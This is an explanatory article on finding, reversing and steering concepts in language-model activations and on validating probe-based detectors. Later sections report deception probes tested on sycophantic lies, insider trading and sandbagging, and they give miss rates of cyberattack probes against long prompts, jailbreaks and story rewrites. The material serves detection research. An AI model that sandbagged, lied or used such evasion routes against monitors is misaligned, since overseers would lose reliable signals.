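# Detecting, flipping and steering concepts inside language models, and how each is validated

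## Concepts inside a model and three things done with them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, and the model turns the last list into probabilities for the next token. Over the past decade, researchers have found that the earlier lists contain information about properties that people can name and label, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a comment is toxic, or which language a text is in. They call such a property a concept.

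People do three things with these traces. They detect a concept by computing a score from the numbers for whether it is present, without changing the model. They flip it by changing the numbers so that the model processes a false statement as it would a true one, or a true one as it would a false one. They steer with it by adding chosen amounts to the numbers while the model writes, to get more or less of the concept in the output. The mathematics is nearly the same for all three, but each involves a different claim about the model, and an experiment that supports one claim may provide no evidence for the others.

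### Activations and the residual stream

An activation, usually written h, is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes at one layer for one token. Its length depends on the model, and Northeastern University's *Week 2* course notes on steering give a typical range of 768 to 12,288 numbers. A five-token sentence in a twelve-layer model produces sixty activations, plus the five vectors that the tokens start from.

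Most language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer add to one another's work instead of replacing it. If a token starts as the vector x₀, the first layer computes two things from it and adds them on:

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀) + MLP(x₀)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token position by itself. The next layer does the same to x₁, and so on. The running total is called the residual stream, a name that steering researchers take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This design makes intervention easy, because a vector added to the stream at layer 10 stays in the sum that every later layer works from, unless a later layer cancels it.

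A sentence has many activations, so anyone looking for a concept has to pick a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto and measured how much the answer changed. It changed when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it, or at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They took the middle group to hold information about the statement as a whole, and looked for the concept of truth there.

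### Concepts as directions

A vector of 5,000 numbers is a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in that space, and an activation lies further along that direction when more of the concept is present. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction w of length one. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers.

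The idea is older than large language models. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, the direction from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the direction from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version for a whole activation, in which each concept has its own vector and the activation h is the sum of those vectors.

The idea that models represent concepts as directions remains a hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test isn't one of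 those represented as directions. They propose making the claim about one concept at a time and specifying the model, layer and data.

How a concept is defined also affects how well a classifier can detect it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Classifiers that separated the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The model did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour, which researchers had tried first.

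### The mean difference

The simplest way to find a direction needs two piles of examples, one with the concept and one without. Run the model on all of them, collect the activation at the chosen layer and token, average each pile, and subtract:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over examples with the concept, μ⁻ is the average over examples without it, and d is the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark computed d from true and false statements about which country a city is in. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used only one example of each kind, subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love".

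The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the piles on average, including things nobody meant to vary. For instance, true statements about cities also tend to be more probable as text. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 on those statements, so a direction computed from them alone might track probability instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated versions of the statements. The correlation for these was −0.63, since the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is still "France", which makes the statement false. With both sets in the piles, much of the difference in probability cancels, leaving the difference in truth.

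Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation, and use its weights. The two methods can disagree even on clean data. If a second concept varies within both piles, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, a probe trained by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the second concept's effect on its score. The mean difference does not tilt, because the second concept averages out. Marks and Tegmark show that, under idealised conditions, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d, where d is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each pile. This tilted direction is better at telling the piles apart, but the mean difference is the more natural guess at how the model stores truth.

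### One formula for the three operations

Write h for the original activation and h′ for the activation after the operation. Then detecting, flipping and steering are all settings of

h′ = h + (w·h + b)v

The bracket measures where h lies along the vector w, with the number b setting the zero point. Its value is the amount of the vector v that is written into the residual stream.

To detect, compute w·h and stop. With v = 0, nothing goes back into the model and h′ = h.

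Flipping a concept uses a w of length one, v = −2w, and a b that makes the bracket zero halfway between the two averages. The bracket is then the signed distance from h to the plane that passes through this midpoint at right angles to w. The edit subtracts twice this distance along w, which moves h to its mirror image on the other side of the plane. Subtracting the distance only once would put h on the plane, which is one way to erase a concept. The part of h at right angles to w does not change.

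Steering adds the same vector to h, whatever the value of h. It sets w = 0 and b = α, so the formula becomes h′ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength.

A toy model with two-number activations illustrates the contrast. Its activations average (4, 3) for toxic comments and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The mean difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). The halfway point is (2.5, 1), so b = −2.3. A new comment with activation (5, 3.5) scores 5.8 − 2.3 = 3.5, on the toxic side. Flipping it gives (0.8, −2.1), with a score of −3.5. Steering it with v = (3, 4) and α = −1 gives (2, −0.5), with a score of −1.5. The table adds a harmless comment with a starting score of −3.5. All scores come from the same detector.

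| Operation | Setting | Toxic comment | Harmless comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | v = 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Flip | v = −2w, b = −2.3 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| Steer away from toxicity | w = 0, b = α = −1, v = (3, 4) | −1.5 | −8.5 |

Flipping turns harmless comments toxic as readily as it turns toxic comments harmless, so a developer who wants only to clean up a model's output would have to apply it just to the toxic ones. Steering moves both comments in the same direction, but it pushes the harmless one's score to −8.5, while the average harmless comment scores −2.5. Activations that extreme may be unlike any the model produces in ordinary use, and this can make its text worse.

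The formula keeps w and v separate because detection directions and steering vectors change differently when the activation space is rescaled, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we double the first number in every activation. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so its first number also doubles. A detection direction's first number must halve to keep the scores the same. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are stored as arrays of the same length, and treating one as the other requires a further assumption about lengths and angles in the space.

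### The claim behind each operation

Detection involves the weakest of the three claims, that the information is present. Lee and colleagues express this as a claim that some linear function of the activation predicts the label, on stated data, with an error below a stated limit. They call it a claim about the formation of a representation and separate it from a claim about the representation's use. A model can contain information that does not affect what it writes next.

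Flipping a concept tests whether the model uses the direction and whether the concept can be reversed without changing anything else. If the model relies on the direction when it judges a statement, reflecting the activation should reverse the judgement. After a successful flip of truth, the model treats "Chicago is in Canada" as true but still processes it as a statement about Chicago and Canada. If the answer changes because the subject has changed or the model has become incoherent, the intervention has not flipped truth.

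The claim in steering is that a stronger push produces more of the concept in text that still reads well. Turner and colleagues lowered the average toxicity score of continuations by the model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but their measure of disfluency, on which lower is better, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. A result at one tuned strength shows an effect and the loss of fluency that came with it. Measurements at several strengths are needed to tell whether doubling the strength would reduce toxicity further or only make the prose worse. Successful steering is also weak evidence about whether the model ordinarily uses the concept, since a large enough push might produce toxic text by a route that the model does not normally take.

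Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, sort experiments in a similar way. Prediction accuracy shows correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the activity tests whether it has an effect. The activity is necessary if performance falls when it is removed, and sufficient if performance recovers when it is restored after complete removal. They also warn that a vector that detects a concept well may not control it.

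### How one direction came to serve for all three

Detection is the oldest of the three. The first examples in Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, date from 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. Belinkov's main criticism of later work is that a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

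Steering grew out of work on image generation, where by 2016 researchers could add a smile to a face by moving along a direction in the model's latent space. Early versions for language models needed a separate classifier or a new optimisation for each vector. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs neither because it gets the vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added to its activations, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Later that year Zou and colleagues grouped reading and control under the name representation engineering, and used vectors found by reading as one of their tools for control. They used addition, conditional addition and projection, which removes the part of an activation that lies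 along a vector, but not reflection. In 2025 *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, surveyed more than 130 papers.

A simple argument supports using the same direction to detect, steer and flip a concept. Suppose an activation is h = su + r, where u is the concept's direction with length one, s is the amount of the concept, and r is everything else, perpendicular to u. Then computing u·h detects the concept by giving s, adding αu steers it by changing s to s + α, and reflecting h along u flips it by changing s to −s. All three results require r to be perpendicular to u. If r has a component along u, the detector also picks up other concepts. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and models appear to store far more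 concepts than that.

Experiments seemed to support using the same vector to detect a concept and to steer it. Marks and Tegmark computed the difference between mean activations on true and false statements, using statements about cities and their negations. This vector also worked as a classifier. They tested it on statements about Spanish vocabulary, adding it to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model's true and false verdicts fully swap, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.85 for false to true and 0.97 for true to false. A logistic-regression probe that classified about as well scored only 0.33 and 0.52, an early sign that detecting a concept well doesn't guarantee steering it well. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues more recently used mean differences to find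 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and shifted the model's choices by steering along the same vectors.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) notes that people used "linear representation" to mean three things: a direction shared among word pairs, a direction that a probe can measure, and a vector that changes the concept when added. It proves that the three coincide under certain assumptions. The proof concerns the last layer, where the model compares its activation with an output vector for every word in the vocabulary, but most detection and steering happens in the middle layers. The probe direction and the added vector also coincide only after a change of geometry. In the model's own coordinates, the added vector is the probe direction multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors, so the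 two can point in quite different directions.

Despite such qualifications, the number of new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to Lee and colleagues. They also found that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify probes and steering vectors, without testing it for the concept and layer being studied. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that steering is much more effective for some concepts than for others, a less uniform result than that assumption would suggest.

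## Reading a concept from activations, and testing the detector

To build a detector, researchers collect labelled texts, choose a layer and a token, fit a classifier to the activations there, and set a score threshold above which the detector flags a text. The fitting can take less than a minute on one graphics processor. It is much harder to show that the classifier responds to the intended concept and will still do so on different texts.

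### Labelled texts

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write true statements of four kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. Gemini then made a false version of each statement in various ways, such as replacing Paris with Berlin, changing 23 pairs of chromosomes to 24, or adding "not". If every false statement had contained "not", a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting that word. Each kind has about 600 true and 600 false statements. A fifth set, on ethics, comes from an existing benchmark.

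Labelling behaviour takes more work, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. To collect examples of sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, Ying and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions with no added context. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user's answer matched the model's original one. The model switched on only 8.5 per cent of questions, so collecting enough lies took many attempts.

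Established datasets contain labelling errors too, so a detector can be marked wrong when its answer is correct. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The probes marked some sentences as ungrammatical that were labelled grammatical, and many of these were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels.

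### Layer and token

Ying and colleagues chose a layer by fitting probes at every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B and comparing how well each probe did on kinds of truth it had not trained on. At the five best layers, they also compared three ways of handling tokens: using only the last token, averaging the activations over the whole response, or treating each token as a separate example. Averaging at layer 33 worked best. In all the models they tested, performance peaked in the middle layers.

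Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token of each text instead of averaging over tokens, because attention can carry information there from all the earlier tokens. Neither choice is right in general. An average includes every part of a response but can dilute the signal from a short incriminating passage, while the last token may hold mostly information about what comes next.

When researchers try many combinations of settings, the best score will be partly due to luck on the texts used for the comparison. They usually address this by dividing the texts into three sets. They fit the classifier on the training set, choose the layer, token and other settings on the validation set, and measure the final detector once on the test set.

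### Mean difference, logistic regression and sparse autoencoders

The mean difference needs no fitting beyond two averages. Its score for a new activation h is the dot product d·h. Logistic regression also computes a dot product, but it adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the resulting probabilities fit the labels:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training a logistic regression lowers the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, usually with a penalty for large weights because activations have many dimensions and labelled examples are few. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, far more than the 1,200 statements in one of Ying and colleagues' sets. With more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore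 no evidence that the detector has found the concept. In Ying and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression transferred between kinds of truth better than either the mean difference or linear discriminant analysis, which computes the tilted direction Σ⁻¹d directly.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. Researchers call these directions features, and many appear to correspond to concepts that people can name. To build a detector, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those alone.

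Kantamneni and colleagues found that using an autoencoder's dictionary of concepts did not improve classifiers overall. They compared methods on 113 datasets, using validation data to pick the best method for each. They picked an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered average test performance. Researchers had hoped the dictionary would help especially when labels were few or noisy, but the result was the same in those cases and when classes were unbalanced.

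Nobody knows which concepts a real model uses, so a detector's poor score could be due to wrong labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules this out by generating artificial activations from known concepts. Logistic regression reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most positives and most of what it flags is correct.

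One advantage of autoencoder features is that a language model can describe each one from the texts that activate it most, but these descriptions can be misleading. One feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Recursive feature machines

All the detectors so far produce their score from a weighted sum. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, instead fit a nonlinear classifier and then extract directions from it. Their classifier, a recursive feature machine, predicts the label of a new activation from the training examples, giving more influence to nearby ones. It measures nearness with the formula

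K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where x and z are two activations, L sets how fast influence fades with distance, and M is a matrix that determines how much a difference in each direction counts. At the start M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.

The method then alternates between two steps. It first fits the classifier f with the current M, by a standard technique called kernel ridge regression. It then computes the gradient of f at every training activation, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and the average of these matrices, the average gradient outer product, becomes the new M:

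M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

When refitted, the classifier gives less weight to differences in directions that barely affected the prediction. After several rounds, Beaglehole and colleagues take the top eigenvectors of M, which are the directions that affect the prediction most, as the concept's directions.

A small case shows why the method averages products instead of the gradients themselves. Suppose that f depends only on how far an activation lies along (0.6, 0.8), but rises with that distance in one region and falls in another. At two training points the gradients might be (0.6, 0.8) and −2 × (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (−0.3, −0.4), because they partly cancel. The outer products do not cancel, since squaring removes the sign, and their average is

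M = [0.9 1.2; 1.2 1.6]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 2.5, and the eigenvalue at right angles to it is 0. The method can thus find a concept that is present at both ends of a direction and absent in the middle, where the mean difference could be zero. But M does not determine whether more of the concept lies towards (0.6, 0.8) or towards (−0.6, −0.8), so the sign has to come from the labels.

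To combine layers, Beaglehole and colleagues train a separate recursive feature machine on the last token's activation at each layer and keep the top few eigenvectors. The activation's dot products with these eigenvectors summarise that layer in a few numbers. They then train a final predictor, either linear regression or another recursive feature machine, on the combined numbers from all layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each. With three eigenvectors per layer, the final predictor would take 96 numbers as input instead of 131,072.

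The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of several detectors on four tests involving hallucinations, which are made-up statements in a model's output. All rows except the last use activations from Llama-3.1-8B. "General" means that the researchers applied directions learned from question answering to other kinds of text. In HaluEval-Wild, detectors sort users' queries into six categories, all of which tend to provoke hallucinations.

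| Detector | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.2 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

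On HaluEval, the nonlinear method scores 0.3 points higher than logistic regression on all layers, and each score has an error margin of 0.2. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild the error margins are about 3 to 6 points, so the order of the top few rows means little. The clearest gain is on the general test, where the recursive feature machine at its best layer had an F1 of 0.669, against 0.244 for logistic regression at its best layer. Logistic regression's score of 71.0 per cent there hides how poorly it did. Another method scored 67.3 per cent with an F1 of 0.025, which implies that it caught almost no hallucinations and that roughly two thirds of the texts contained none. But combining layers raised logistic regression's F1 to 0.638, so most of the gap closes without a nonlinear method.

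Results for other concepts also vary. With activations from Llama-3.3-70B, the best-layer recursive feature machine reached an F1 of 0.850 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, against 0.731 for logistic regression. On TruthGen, a set of true and false statements, the two scored 0.909 and 0.907. For toxic chat messages, a model designed for that benchmark scored 0.772, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.754. GPT-4o scored lower than the best activation-based detector on all three benchmarks, but it is a 2024 model and a weak baseline by current standards.

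The same four researchers published a later version of this work in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the work covered 512 concepts, each needing fewer than 500 training examples. The researchers used only open models because the method needs access to activations.

### What a high AUC shows

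Most studies of detectors report the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two lies score 5 and 2, and three honest answers score 3, 1 and 0. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC well above 0.5 on texts the detector was not trained on shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label in those texts. An AUC well below 0.5 also shows this, but means the detector usually scores negative examples above positive ones.

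The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. If a new format adds 10 to every score in the example, the AUC remains 0.83, but a threshold of 4, which used to flag one lie and no honest answers, now flags everything. The AUC also counts all parts of the ranking equally, but the few negatives with the highest scores matter most when a detector must rarely flag harmless texts.

For a detector that has to act, the share of positives it catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept is more useful than its AUC. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, reports an AUC of 0.979 for its falsification probe. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of falsification cases. With a limit of 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. A reader who saw only the AUC would probably have expected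 much higher figures for both.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its training labels even if the model doesn't represent the concept in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. For a probe that labels each word's part of speech, they built a second task in which every distinct word has a part of speech drawn at random. "Dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in the language model reflects this arbitrary assignment, so a probe can succeed only by memorising it. They defined a probe's selectivity as

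selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points, and much of its success may come from its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. This is one reason to prefer simple detectors, though the networks did better on the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words.

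Within a year, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized this design, though it agreed that probes need a baseline. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, so the control task is a poor match for a real task in which context matters.

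Later controls are designed around the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so position alone does not explain their success.

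A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target concept, so the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Random labels break the link between the text and the concept, but also between the text and anything else that happened to go with the concept. A probe that detects toxic comments by their capital letters would therefore have high selectivity, because it would score well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

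### Surface cues

Kantamneni and colleagues found such a cue in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, and it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a detector reading the last token could score well without any information about style or authorship. A logistic regression classifier had picked up the same cue. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

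In another of the paper's datasets, the task was to identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency. One feature reached an AUC of 0.782, though it responded to strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation.

Both cues were easy to find once someone looked at which texts scored highest. Researchers can take a quicker precaution by training a classifier on the suspected cues, such as length, punctuation and the last character, instead of on activations. If it does nearly as well as the probe, results on that dataset are not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond those cues. Removing the cues from the data is better still, but researchers can only remove the ones they have thought of. Changing the texts more broadly can expose others.

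### New languages and new kinds of deception

In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues used a single autoencoder feature to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. The feature's AUC was 0.99 in English but fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore accurate only for English.

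Deception probes show a similar weakness when the scenario changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's honest and deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios. They then tested it on two insider-trading scenarios and one sandbagging scenario (deliberately performing below one's ability). The AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging.

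Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most and trained new probes within this reduced space, this time on examples from each test scenario. These probes reached 0.869 on sandbagging and at least 0.936 on both insider-trading tests, so the reduced space did contain the information needed for detection. The original probe had failed because it learned a direction suited to role-play.

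They also tried to find a better direction without labels from the new scenarios. A language model read the texts at the two extremes of each of the 100 directions, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to hold elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 top-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, which would still be nearly useless as an alarm.

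Ying and colleagues varied what makes a statement dishonest. Besides the five kinds of truth and the sycophantic lies, they built a set in which the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, the researchers count a true statement as the lie. This separates whether a statement is literally true from whether saying it is honest.

Probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies and on the reversed set. A probe trained on the reversed set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect literal truth with the sign reversed.

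Training a probe on all the datasets together restored good performance on each of them, so a single direction can cover them all. The poor transfer between pairs came from training on too narrow a sample, and a study that tested only pairs could have wrongly concluded that no common direction exists. However, the joint probe had trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible, and they warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected.

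They also looked for a measure that explains which probes transfer. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights predicted transfer poorly, accounting for 56 per cent of the variation. A version that takes the data into account explained 98 per cent:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This quantity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes with very different weights can still give similar scores if the weights differ mostly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. The measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because computing w_B requires labelled examples from the new dataset, B.

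Further training of the model also affects how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, the AUC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. A probe therefore needs to be retested whenever the model is updated.

### Long texts and disguised attacks

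A change in the format of prompts can harm a detector's accuracy as much as a change in subject. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest was a linear probe that scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.69 per cent of these requests in short prompts and 99.13 per cent in very long ones, where the request came before, after or between large amounts of code.

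The averaging explains most of this. If an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes about one part in 9,000 to the average. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt of the same length could then score too high. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest of these averages as the score.

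The table compares this selected probe with the simple average. Neither was trained on long prompts. "Harmless security questions" are requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach happened.

| Test texts | Error | Simple average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.41% | 6.71% |
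| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 8.20% | 11.48% |
| Long ordinary prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.23% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 63.32% | 26.25% |
| Long attacks | Misses | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Misses | 70.48% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by a model | Misses | 47.56% | 42.46% |

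The two probes would have looked similar if tested only on short prompts. The selected probe is far better on long texts and known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), but it still misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns and more than two fifths of the rewritten ones. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, training on long prompts instead of redesigning the probe reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 1.34 per cent, at 22 times the training cost.

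### Thresholds and rare behaviour

A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms. *AgentDecept* sets the threshold by fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate on harmless texts. Kramár and colleagues assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Ordinary traffic gets the largest weight because almost all prompts are harmless, while the small weight on security questions tolerates some false alarms on those that closely resemble attacks. Their validation and test sets contain different kinds of text, so the test also shows whether the threshold still works when the kind of text changes.

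The rarity of the behaviour has a larger effect than most people expect. Suppose that 10 out of a million conversations show it, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show the behaviour | 10 | 9 |
| Do not show it | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Of roughly 1,009 alarms, 9 are right, which is fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if a share π of conversations shows the behaviour, the detector catches a share t of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of alarms that are right is

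πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If the behaviour occurred in half of all conversations, which is about the proportion in many test sets, more than 99.8 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. Its AUC would be unchanged, because the detector itself is no better.

The false-alarm rate in the example is not pessimistic, since the lowest rate that Kramár and colleagues measured for any of their classifiers on short ordinary prompts was 0.1 per cent. At its stricter threshold, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per turn. If its rates applied to whole conversations, it would find about 2 of the 10 cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. But a harmless conversation of 20 turns would have an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of raising at least one false alarm, if errors were independent between turns.

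Half of the alarms in the example would be right only if the detector raised no more than about 9 false alarms among the 999,990 harmless conversations, a rate of 0.0009 per cent. The original detector is still useful as a first filter, because it reduces a million conversations to about 1,000 that a slower and more accurate check can then examine. Among those, 1 in 112 shows the behaviour, compared with 1 in 100,000 before filtering. Blocking users or closing accounts based on the alarm alone would nearly always punish the wrong person.

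### What a test set must contain

The base rate determines how many harmless texts a test needs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms, and supporting 0.0009 per cent takes more than 300,000. Most of these texts should be ordinary traffic, in the proportions expected in use. Harmless texts that resemble the target, such as fiction about lying or questions about past cyberattacks, should form a separate group, because an average over ordinary traffic will hide errors on them.

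Positive examples should include behaviour that the model produced itself, as in Ying and colleagues' sycophancy set. A lie that researchers wrote into the model's response may differ from a lie the model would tell, and a probe might detect that difference. The test data should cover whole topics, formats, languages and kinds of deception that are absent from the training data, with a separate result for each. Both versions of a paired statement should go in the same set, because otherwise a true statement in training and its false version in the test would share most of their words. People should check a sample of the labels, especially where the detector's output differs from the label.

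If users may try to evade the detector, the test should include attacks designed to evade it. Rewriting an attack can make it harmless, so Kramár and colleagues used a judge model to confirm that the responses to their rewritten prompts were still harmful. Without that check, harmless rewrites that the detector correctly ignored would have counted as misses.

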